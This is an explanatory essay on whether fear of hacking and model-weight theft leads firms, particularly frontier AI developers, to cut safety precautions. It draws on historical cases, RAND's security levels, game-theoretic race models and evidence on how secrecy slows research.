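# Do firms cut safety precautions because they fear being hacked? Incentives, historical cases and the evidence from AI developers

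## What would it mean for a firm to cut safety because it fears being hacked?

A measure against theft can make an accident deadlier. The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York commonly locked one of its exits to stop employees stealing, according to Baruch College, and when fire broke out in March 1911, the locked door trapped workers on the ninth floor. The fire killed 146 people. The locked door was one of several causes of the deaths. A fire escape also collapsed, and the fire brigade's ladders could not reach above the sixth floor, according to Remember the Triangle Fire's *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire*.

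Many organisations, such as chemical plants, hospitals and AI companies, have to guard against both accidents and people who want to rob, spy on or sabotage them. Usually they can do both, but sometimes the people in charge give up some protection against accidents to get more protection against attackers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), have strong reasons to fear theft, and their models could do serious harm by accident. It therefore matters in practice whether fear of theft makes these companies less careful.

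### Safety, security and precautions

Safety means protection against accidents and unintended harm, including harm to outsiders. Security means protection against people who mean to steal, spy, tamper or attack. The difference is intent, so the same fire is a safety problem if a worker starts it by accident and a security problem if the worker starts it on purpose.

Researchers do not all draw the line there. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a 2020 collection of essays, Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe a second approach, based on the direction of the harm. Safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. Many languages have only one word for both. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote a chapter of the book, defines safety as freedom from losses, whatever their cause, so it includes security. Her example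 is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme by making centrifuges spin too fast. She points out that a mechanical speed limiter would protect a centrifuge equally well from sabotaged software and from a confused operator.

Leveson's advice is good engineering and a useful reminder that one measure can serve both safety and security. But the distinction by intent is still needed to ask whether a firm gave up one for the other.

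A safety precaution is anything that makes an accident less likely or less harmful, such as a test, a delay, an alarm, an outside review or a published warning. Security measures often involve the same doors, computers and people as safety precautions, so the two can interfere with each other. For example, the manufacturer Johns-Manville fitted a security lock to a door in its research building, and anyone leaving had to press an electronic device before the panic bar would work. Hillenbrand (1981), an official at the US workplace safety regulator, replied that this broke the rule on fire exits, because people in a smoke-filled room might not find the device and would be trapped. Hillenbrand did permit a relay that alerts a security monitor when someone opens the door, provided that it does not slow anyone down.

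Johns-Manville could therefore have watched its door without endangering its staff; the danger came from the particular lock it chose. Such a design isn't suitable everywhere. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* lets prisons and mental institutions lock exits from the inside, but only if supervisors are on duty continuously and the employer has a plan for getting everyone out. In effect, the regulator accepts the loss of one precaution and requires others in return. The nuclear industry follows a similar principle. Evrard, an official quoted in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *New Publication*, wants plants to design safety and security measures together so that neither compromises the other.

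### What counts as a cut

A firm cuts safety because it fears being hacked if that fear leads it to take fewer precautions than it otherwise would. "Hacked" here covers attacks by dishonest employees and foreign spies as well as break-ins over a network. The fear counts even if no attack has ever happened.

A firm cuts safety because it fears being hacked if it takes fewer precautions than it would with nothing to fear from thieves. Suppose a developer normally tests each new model for six weeks, but shortens the tests to four after learning that hackers have broken into a competitor. Fear caused the cut if the developer would otherwise have kept to six weeks, but not if it would have made the same cut anyway because customers were waiting. A firm can even cut safety in this sense while increasing its precautions, if fear leads it to extend testing from six weeks to eight when it would otherwise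 have extended it to ten. A firm that has always tested for three days may be reckless, but the short tests alone do not show that fear of theft influenced it.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead for the same reason. A cut also isn't necessarily a mistake, since giving up two days of testing to prevent a disastrous theft could be worthwhile.

### Three responses and a pretext

Fear of being hacked can lead a firm to cut safety in three ways. The first is **hurrying**, which means spending less time on safety because theft could hand the work to a rival. A developer might plan to spend two months testing a new model before release. If its managers believe that a competitor will have a stolen copy within weeks, they may cut the testing short and release the model while it is still ahead. Everyone keeps the access they had before and every safeguard still works, but the safety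 staff don't have time to finish testing.

**Restricting access** means limiting who may see information or use a system in order to prevent theft or attack. Compartmentalisation is a stricter form in which each person gets only the information their own task requires. An engineer who inspects a cooling pump might then never learn that a colleague has changed the valve that feeds it. Paul Schulman studies organisations that run hazardous systems with very few failures. In his chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, he explains that such organisations depend on people talking across departments, and that a policy of containing information about plans and decisions makes this harder.

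A firm may also **install a measure that disables a safeguard**, such as a padlock on a fire exit. The exit won't open even if the staff had plenty of time and knew all about the danger. Schulman gives the seemingly similar example of cockpit doors, which airlines strengthened after the attacks of September 2001 to keep terrorists out. The co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 later used such a door to lock out the captain before deliberately flying the aircraft into a mountainside. By the test of intent, the door was a security measure that helped a different attacker. If it had instead kept help from reaching a pilot who had collapsed, it would have made flying less safe.

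A **pretext** is easy to mistake for any of these. It is a security reason that a firm gives for a decision it made for another reason, such as avoiding embarrassment. Suppose a factory manager locks the back door to stop workers from taking cigarette breaks, but tells the inspector it is to keep out thieves. The locked door is just as dangerous as if the manager's explanation were true. But the manager would have locked it even if there were no thieves, so fear of theft did not reduce safety at that factory.

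In real cases, motives are usually mixed. A document that would embarrass a company may also be useful to an attacker, and managers may withhold it for both reasons. Fear of hacking made the difference if they would have published the document had they not been worried about attackers.

### When secrecy costs safety

World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* says that nuclear security often restricts information to as few people as possible, while nuclear safety frequently relies on transparency. But a plant can keep some information secret without reducing safety. For example, knowing when guards change shift doesn't help anyone prevent a leak.

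Schulman warns that publishing an assessment of a system's weak points can also do harm, because attackers could target those points. They could also attack places ranked as unlikely targets, expecting nobody to be defending them.

Less openness counts as a cut in safety only when someone who could have prevented harm loses information or access. This person might be a safety engineer, an outside inspector, a firefighter or a neighbour who would have moved away from the danger. A developer that stops publishing its training methods inconveniences its competitors, but it reduces safety only if someone was using the published details to find faults. If the same developer stops outside testers from using its models, it is much more likely to have reduced safety, though a few trusted testers with full access might still find most of what the larger group would have found.

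### Why guarding an AI model is itself a safety precaution

An AI model consists largely of its **model weights**, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. They are attractive to steal because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models use to handle text.

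A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without access to the weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. RAND counts this technique, called **distillation**, among the ways of attacking a model. A developer with perfectly guarded weights could therefore still have reason to fear anyone able to collect enough of its model's answers.

Both kinds of copying threaten a developer's **lead**, the time a rival would need to match its current ability. Stolen weights could reduce a lead of many months to almost nothing, at least for the stolen model, if the thief has the computers to run it. Distillation usually removes only part of the lead. The lead matters to safety as well as profit, because a developer that is well ahead can pause to run more tests without being overtaken.

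Most of the leading developers have a **safety framework**, a published policy on which safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts to manage risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of the practices by law.

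These frameworks usually treat the protection of model weights as one of the safeguards. A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for users who try to get around the refusals, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, as RAND points out. The thief might misuse the model deliberately or cause an accident that the developer's checks would have prevented. Guarding the weights makes both less likely, so it is a safety precaution as well as a security measure.

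Brundage goes further in *Why Security Comes First*, arguing that nobody can govern a technology that will not stay in one place, or make sure that its owners handle it carefully without knowing who they are. He accepts that safety is also very important, but considers security more urgent. This is a convincing argument for guarding the weights, but a weaker one for putting security ahead of safety, because a well-guarded model can still cause an accident when the company that built it uses it. The argument also applies only to models that a developer keeps to itself, since there is no point in guarding its own copies once it has released the weights to the public.

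For an AI developer, "cutting safety for security" means trading one protection for another. Suppose a company shuts out independent testers because one of them might leak the model. This reduces the danger from a stolen copy but increases the danger that a fault in the model goes unnoticed. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a theft is, what the testers would have found, and whether shutting them out would stop a thief.

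### How strong a thief can a developer keep out?

The usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights is a five-step scale from RAND, based on the strongest attacker the developer can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
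| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

A developer at SL3 should be able to keep out a well-known criminal group or catch an employee who tries to steal the weights, but it should not expect to stop a major government's hackers. SL5 is meant to stop those hackers even at their most determined. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to a Financial Times account relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

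Moving up the scale requires more than extra spending. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL3 onwards it wants fewer people to have access to the weights, and at SL4 it expects a company to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. Some of the experts it interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

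Part of the disagreement may have a technical solution, as the Johns-Manville door did. RAND recommends software that lets people work with a model while making it hard for them to copy the weights, and says most uses of a model don't require free access to the weights. Safety testers who only need to question the model could work as before, but those who need to examine the weights directly would need the developer to make an exception.

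## Why might fear of theft make a firm hurry, and why might it not?

A developer that cannot keep out a major government's hackers has to plan for them copying its best model. After a theft, the thief could get ahead while the developer kept testing, which gives the developer a reason to hurry. That reason is weaker than it looks, because hurrying does little to prevent theft, and if theft is easy enough there may not be much point in winning the race.

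### The argument for hurrying

Safety work takes time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of its model Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic thereby gave up the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Amodei believes this had real commercial consequences. According to Semafor, Anthropic has since said that making powerful AI safe could take time, and that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development to allow for it.

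A lead over rivals gives a firm time to finish its safety tests, but theft of the model's weights can wipe out that lead. The developer then has to choose between finishing the tests and staying ahead. The pressure to hurry would be greatest with a model that can greatly speed up AI research, because the thief could use the stolen copy to help develop a successor while the developer was still testing the original.

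Fear of theft can have a similar effect before anything is stolen. A developer that expects a theft within the year also expects to lose its lead. It may prefer to release the model and sign up customers while it is still ahead, rather than use that time for tests and end up level with the thief anyway.

But the weights stay on the developer's computers after an early release, so a thief can still take them. Release also makes distillation easier, because outsiders can start collecting the model's answers. A firm therefore gains from hurrying only if being first brings something that a later theft would not undo, such as loyal customers, or if waiting makes theft more likely.

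### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that winning the market is worth 100 to a firm, sharing it with a thief is worth 50, and an accident leaves the firm with nothing. If the firm releases its model now, there is a 20% chance of an accident. Six months of safety work would cut that to 10%.

Suppose also that theft can happen only during the six months, with probability p, and that thieves lose interest once the model is out. Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average. Waiting is worth

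0.9 × (100 − 50p) = 90 − 45p.

With no chance of theft, waiting is worth 90 and hurrying is worth 80, so the firm waits. Once the chance of theft, p, exceeds 10/45, or about 22%, waiting is worth less than 80, so the firm does better to hurry. At 40%, waiting is worth only 72.

The answer changes if theft is equally likely whether or not the firm waits. Releasing now is then worth 0.8 × (100 − 50p) and waiting is worth 0.9 × (100 − 50p), so waiting is better at every value of p. Even a firm that is certain its model will be stolen should finish the safety work, because it would still have half the market to lose in an accident.

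The decision therefore depends on how much theft risk waiting adds. If there is a 40% chance of theft even when the firm releases now, hurrying is worthwhile only if waiting would raise that chance to about 58% or more. A firm that cuts its tests after hearing of a break-in at a competitor may reduce its own profits if hackers would be just as likely to get in after the release.

The 22% threshold depends on the assumed numbers. If sharing the market were worth 80 instead of 50, the firm would hurry only when the chance of theft was above 56%. If the safety work cut the risk of an accident to 5% instead of 10%, the threshold would be 32%.

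The firm's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If an accident would do 100 worth of damage to outsiders and the firm had to pay for it, the firm would wait unless the chance of theft was above 44%. So when the chance is between 22% and 44%, the firm hurries only because it doesn't have to pay for that damage.

### How a lead lets a firm be careful

In the example, only one firm makes choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team decides how careful to be based partly on how it expects its rivals to respond.

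Each team has a random **capability** between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a **safety level**, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its **enmity** towards rivals. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

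Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the next by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The second team's AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, so that is the most it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

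s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. It sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster when e = 1 | Chance of disaster when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

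Theft would shrink a leader's lead and so move it down the table. Between bitter rivals, a theft that cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 would double the chance of disaster. Where enmity is only 0.5, the leader can take full precautions with any lead of at least 0.5, so it could lose a little of a large lead without becoming less careful. If the thief caught up completely, the leader would abandon its precautions at any level of enmity.

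The race model does not include theft. Each team's capability stays fixed during the race, and each team picks its safety level only once. Treating theft as a reduction in a firm's lead extends the model, and this extension fits a firm whose AI model has already been stolen better than one that only fears a break-in. It also assumes that the thief gains capability from the copy immediately, although running and improving a stolen AI model takes computers and skilled staff.

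### Luck and information

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They write about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is otherwise much the same. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of beating its rival is

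exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m is the **decisiveness** of the race, meaning how much a small advantage in performance affects the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, a 73% chance when m is 10, and near certainty when m is 100.

When decisiveness is low, a state that skimps on safety hardly improves its chance of winning, so even rivals who know they are level have little reason to skimp. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why leading AI companies could publish results about what their models can do and still invest heavily in safety research. In that case, a theft that wiped out a lead would do much less damage than the table above implies. But the researchers expect decisiveness to be higher when a new technology is a refined version of an existing one, as many new AI models are.

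Thieves may also take information. A spy who copies no weights can still find out how far a rival has got, and this could affect how careful both sides are. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions:

- If the n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each sets its safety level at μ/(en).
- A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses Δ/e, as above.

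With two teams, an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and a maximum safety level of 1, the model gives a 0% chance of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. A team that also knows its rival's capability may cut corners even when it is strong, if the rival is close behind. With less enmity, disaster can be less likely when each team knows both capabilities than when it knows only its own.

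Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities. Two states that compare their capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. A leak that revealed every state's capabilities to all of them could therefore make a race safer. But espionage usually informs only the spy, and neither model covers that case.

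A firm that wrongly believed a competitor had obtained its model could shorten its tests unnecessarily. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention earlier work showing that a state may similarly invest too much in capability if it overestimates its rival.

### When rivals slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government making them.

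In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to raise its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability rises.

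A firm **races** if it always develops at full speed. Two level firms are **pacing** if they move forward together at speed g, exactly on the threshold, where there is no risk. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plan. Which patterns are possible depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

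| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The cutoffs reflect what a firm gives up by slowing down, which reduces its speed by 1 − g. For each unit of capability it forgoes, the firm loses α if it slows down alone, but only α − β if its rival slows down too, because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss.

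Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but it means the leader does worse by slowing down unless it can expect its rival to slow down too.

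This model doesn't include a thief either. But a firm might expect a thief to press ahead with a stolen copy no matter what the firm does. It would then be in much the same position as a firm whose rival always races, and slowing down would be worthwhile only above the upper cutoff. In the middle range, fear of theft could therefore persuade it to race.

Secrecy can make pacing harder to sustain. In a second version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, a firm racing in secret can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing too. When the danger is moderate, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and can last at any delay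 when the danger is high.

Security that hides a firm's progress from spies also hides it from honest competitors, who may hurry as a result even if nobody steals anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the firm could report on models before the firm deploys them. Competitors would then learn how far the firm had progressed without getting the weights. But such news could also speed a rival up. Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that a rival may learn even from a safety warning that it has fallen behind.

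### Why easy theft might calm a race

If the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, a firm gains less by coming first and loses less by coming second. Better security would then give everyone more reason to race.

The earlier numbers illustrate this. Suppose the loser has a probability t of stealing the winner's model. If the theft succeeds, the two firms share the market and get 50 each. Otherwise, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. The winner can therefore expect 100 − 50t and the loser 50t, so winning is worth 100 − 100t more than losing. That difference is 100 if theft is impossible, 50 if it has an even chance of success, and zero if it is certain to succeed.

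However, theft may have to be very likely before it discourages firms from rushing. Suppose two evenly matched firms are both willing to do the six months of safety work. Each wins half the time and can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. If one of them skips the work, it is sure to finish first and can expect 0.8 × (100 − 50t), which is more than 45 unless the chance of theft, t, is above 87.5%. With these numbers, a developer with a 50% chance of having its model stolen still has good reason to rush.

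*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the argument to countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing hope that the first country to build it will be able to dominate all the others. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop states from stealing their models, and probably won't be able to soon, so a country that falls behind may always be able to catch up by theft. They also expect sabotage and military attacks to slow the leader. In their illustrative table of payoffs, racing while the other country holds back is therefore worth 3 instead of 4, which is no better than if both hold back, so racing is no longer the best choice in every case. They admit that developers might use AI to improve their defences,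 which would weaken the argument.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly shows that racing companies would slow down voluntarily if each published every advance immediately. In his main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. At the common pace that is best for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. They would choose this pace if they published everything, because nobody could get ahead and each company would bear the full risk created by its research, which would advance everyone. The 18 months and the 75% are assumed, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

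Theft would work like publication if it were instant, complete and mutual, but real theft isn't. Gan points out that a delay in publishing gives a company back part of its head start, and that research kept private gives it a reason to speed up again. Theft may have similar effects, because a thief may take months to get in and is unlikely to share its own discoveries in return. The thief may also not be the competitor the developer worries about most. The most capable thieves work for governments, while a developer's closest competitors may be companies in its own country that would never break into its computers. Theft by a foreign government leaves the developer with almost as much reason to beat those companies as before.

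The effect of a theft also depends on what the thief does after catching up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that this varies with how hostile the states are to each other. If they are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so a successful theft could add to the danger. If they are very hostile and the state behind is fairly close, it is willing to cut corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

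Easy theft can therefore discourage a firm from rushing to take the lead, but encourage a firm that is already ahead to use its lead quickly. Better security makes the lead more valuable, which gives every competitor more reason to rush for it, but it also gives the leader time it can choose to spend on safety.

### How people behave when they fall behind

All of these models assume that the people in charge work out what is best for them and do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants online and had them play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

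In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, and tied players shared it. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

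Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The clearest of the other patterns they found was that players copied their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, when a player was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This second result only just reached statistical significance, and did not when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Because the researchers had not planned these analyses beforehand, both results need confirmation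 in a new experiment.

The experiment fits the idea that losing ground makes people less careful, but it cannot show that theft has this effect. The players could not steal anything, and they fell behind only because their opponents moved faster. They could also see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, whereas a developer may not know that anyone has copied its model. A firm that loses its whole lead to a thief ends up level with its rival, not behind. And no player had to decide how to use a lead that might soon be stolen, as a developer worried about hackers must.

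## Why might guarding against theft get in the way of safety work?

Staff and outside experts need some access to a model to look for hazards in it, but anyone with access might also steal the model or let a thief in by mistake. If a firm limits access to prevent theft, it can shut out people who would have found faults. Its safety work can then be poor even if it takes all the time it needs.

### More testers, more ways in

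Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each person who examines a model has a 2% chance of noticing a particular dangerous fault and a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights. If one person's chances don't affect another's, the totals are:

| People with access | Chance that someone finds the fault | Chance that someone leaks the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

If the firm gives only 20 people access, it will probably miss the fault, but if it gives 200 people full access, the weights will probably leak. The firm could instead let the extra 180 people only query the model over a monitored connection, which might cut each person's chance of leaking the weights to a tenth of what it was. The overall chance of a leak would then be 17%, and the firm would still be almost certain to find the fault, provided that queries can reveal it.

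Real testers are also less independent than this, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A few outsiders may therefore help more than many extra employees.

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months, leaving only a few dozen people to work out whether the system is trustworthy. The White House might know, but it would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one could leak the secret. The essay proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company still uses internally, without giving them the weights. It estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. That figure is a guess, and many of those researchers would be less useful than an employee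 who knows the model well.

The essay's author used to think openness would do harm by intensifying the race between developers. The author now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can either way, and expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. If so, secrecy mostly keeps information from people who could have helped. But a rival that isn't yet racing as hard as it can might still speed up if it learns that it is behind.

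### How restrictions slow the work

The simplest problem is delay. Under strict security, a researcher may need permission to run an experiment or install a tool, and a false alarm may lock the researcher out until someone investigates. New staff may wait much longer. In American laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses, background investigations take 3 to 24 months, and medical and behavioural screening takes another month or two, sometimes more, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012). Some of that time is spent checking that people are healthy enough for the work, but an AI developer with similar rules could still release several models before a newly hired safety expert was allowed to work on one.

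Security can also rule out some experiments. A firm may forbid staff to take large amounts of data out of its secure network, in case the data reveal too much about the weights. This is a particular problem for **interpretability** research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A firm may also stop staff from using its newest model for everyday work, leaving safety researchers without their most capable assistant.

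Compartmentalisation leaves researchers with fewer colleagues to consult. Brundage warns in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it puts fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's guide to the US government's secrecy rules, explains that a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem fully with a colleague in another group of the same organisation who has an equal clearance but no "need to know".

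Teams that can't see each other's results may also repeat work or miss a chance to build on it. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that later patents were less likely to cite inventions kept secret for a long time, apparently because fewer people had developed them further. The orders do seem to have kept the technology out of public view. Gross studied a range of inventions, including radar and synthetic materials, so the result shows that secrecy can hold back research but not how much it slows safety work.

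Research on dangerous germs is a closer comparison, because much of it aims to protect people from them. The United States tightened its rules on who may possess such germs after someone posted anthrax spores to victims in 2001. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives figures for the number of research papers per million dollars of funding:

| Subject of research | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
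|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Output per dollar fell for all three, but it fell furthest where the rules applied. Morse does not blame the rules alone. The comparison does not account for differences in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola went up, because the government spent much more on studying these germs. The rules also required training and suitable facilities, so some of the extra money paid for protection against accidents. In a later survey, 93.4% of the researchers who responded still thought the government should regulate these germs.

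Strict security at an AI developer slows down the people building more powerful models as well as the people checking them. If it slows both equally, the safety staff can still do as much work before each release. Safety suffers if their work slows down more, which may well happen because much of today's safety research involves testing the newest model to see how it misbehaves, and this requires wide access to it. But none of the figures above separates safety research from other research.

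Brundage accepts that security is costly but still wants developers to protect their most important weights very strongly. Like RAND, he thinks most people can work with a model without direct access to its weights. A trillion weights would also take up a few terabytes, so a data centre could make them very hard to steal by limiting how fast information leaves.

Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Brundage suspects that protecting most of them would cost too much. Safety is another reason to concentrate on the weights, because protecting them interferes less with conversations between teams. Rules against those conversations do little to contain ideas that employees can remember, but they do stop colleagues from catching each other's mistakes.

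### Does secrecy hide mistakes?

Any specialist in the world can check openly published research for errors, but a classified report may reach only a few reviewers, and perhaps none of them knows the subject well enough to judge it. Quist concludes that classified reports may therefore contain more errors than published ones, and that secret projects are more likely to pursue dead ends.

Quist's example is the British navy, which chose a system for aiming its ships' guns in 1912 and 1913. The navy kept both the competing systems and the selection process secret. This was a major reason why it picked the inferior system, and the mistake did it serious harm at the Battle of Jutland. Secrecy can protect a bad decision from criticism, as it did here, but one example doesn't show how often that happens, and Quist doesn't count the errors in secret and open research. Companies also develop many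 products in secret without obvious disaster, although they usually find out about their mistakes once customers start using the products.

Secrecy can also stop an enemy from discovering its mistakes. During the Second World War, German scientists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, so they stopped seriously considering it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. American scientists measured it correctly, used graphite in their first reactors and withheld the result. Quist thinks German research would probably have gone much better if the Americans had published it. This is a good argument for secrecy, but it also shows how an error can survive when the people who could correct it keep quiet.

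The Manhattan Project was highly compartmentalised and still produced excellent results. Quist attributes this partly to the fact that the project employed most of the world's experts in the field, so information could reach the people best able to use it. No single AI company employs such a large share of the people who could find faults in its models.

Secrecy usually only delays an adversary. In the spring of 1939, groups in three countries independently estimated how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases within a few weeks of each other, so keeping one group's result secret would have achieved very little. Quist recommends weighing the delay to an adversary against the delay to one's own research. For an AI developer, this means asking how long a restriction would delay a thief and which faults its own staff might miss in the meantime.

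### Who pays for a theft and who pays for an accident?

A firm may get this comparison wrong because it doesn't bear all the losses. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. Much of that loss falls on the firm, whereas an accident may harm people who have never done business with it. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts may therefore worry too much about theft compared with accidents.

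Suppose shutting out independent testers would lower the chance of theft by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of a serious accident by 1 point. A theft would cost the firm $100 million and outsiders another $100 million. An accident would cost the firm $50 million and outsiders $500 million. On average, shutting out the testers saves the firm $2 million in thefts and costs it $0.5 million in accidents, so it shuts them out. When outsiders' losses are included, shutting them out saves $4 million but costs $5.5 million, so the firm should have let the testers in.

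This assumes that every theft costs the firm money. Brundage points out that the public may never learn about a hack, so it could harm users and national security without directly harming the company's finances or reputation. If the firm in the example expected only one theft in five to cost it anything, shutting out the testers would save it $0.4 million. That is less than the $0.5 million it would lose through accidents, so it would let them in.

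But the same firm would also neglect useful security. For example, it wouldn't buy a $1 million alarm that lowered the chance of theft by 2 percentage points without affecting anyone's safety work. The firm would gain only $0.4 million from the alarm, even though the firm and outsiders would save $2.4 million combined.

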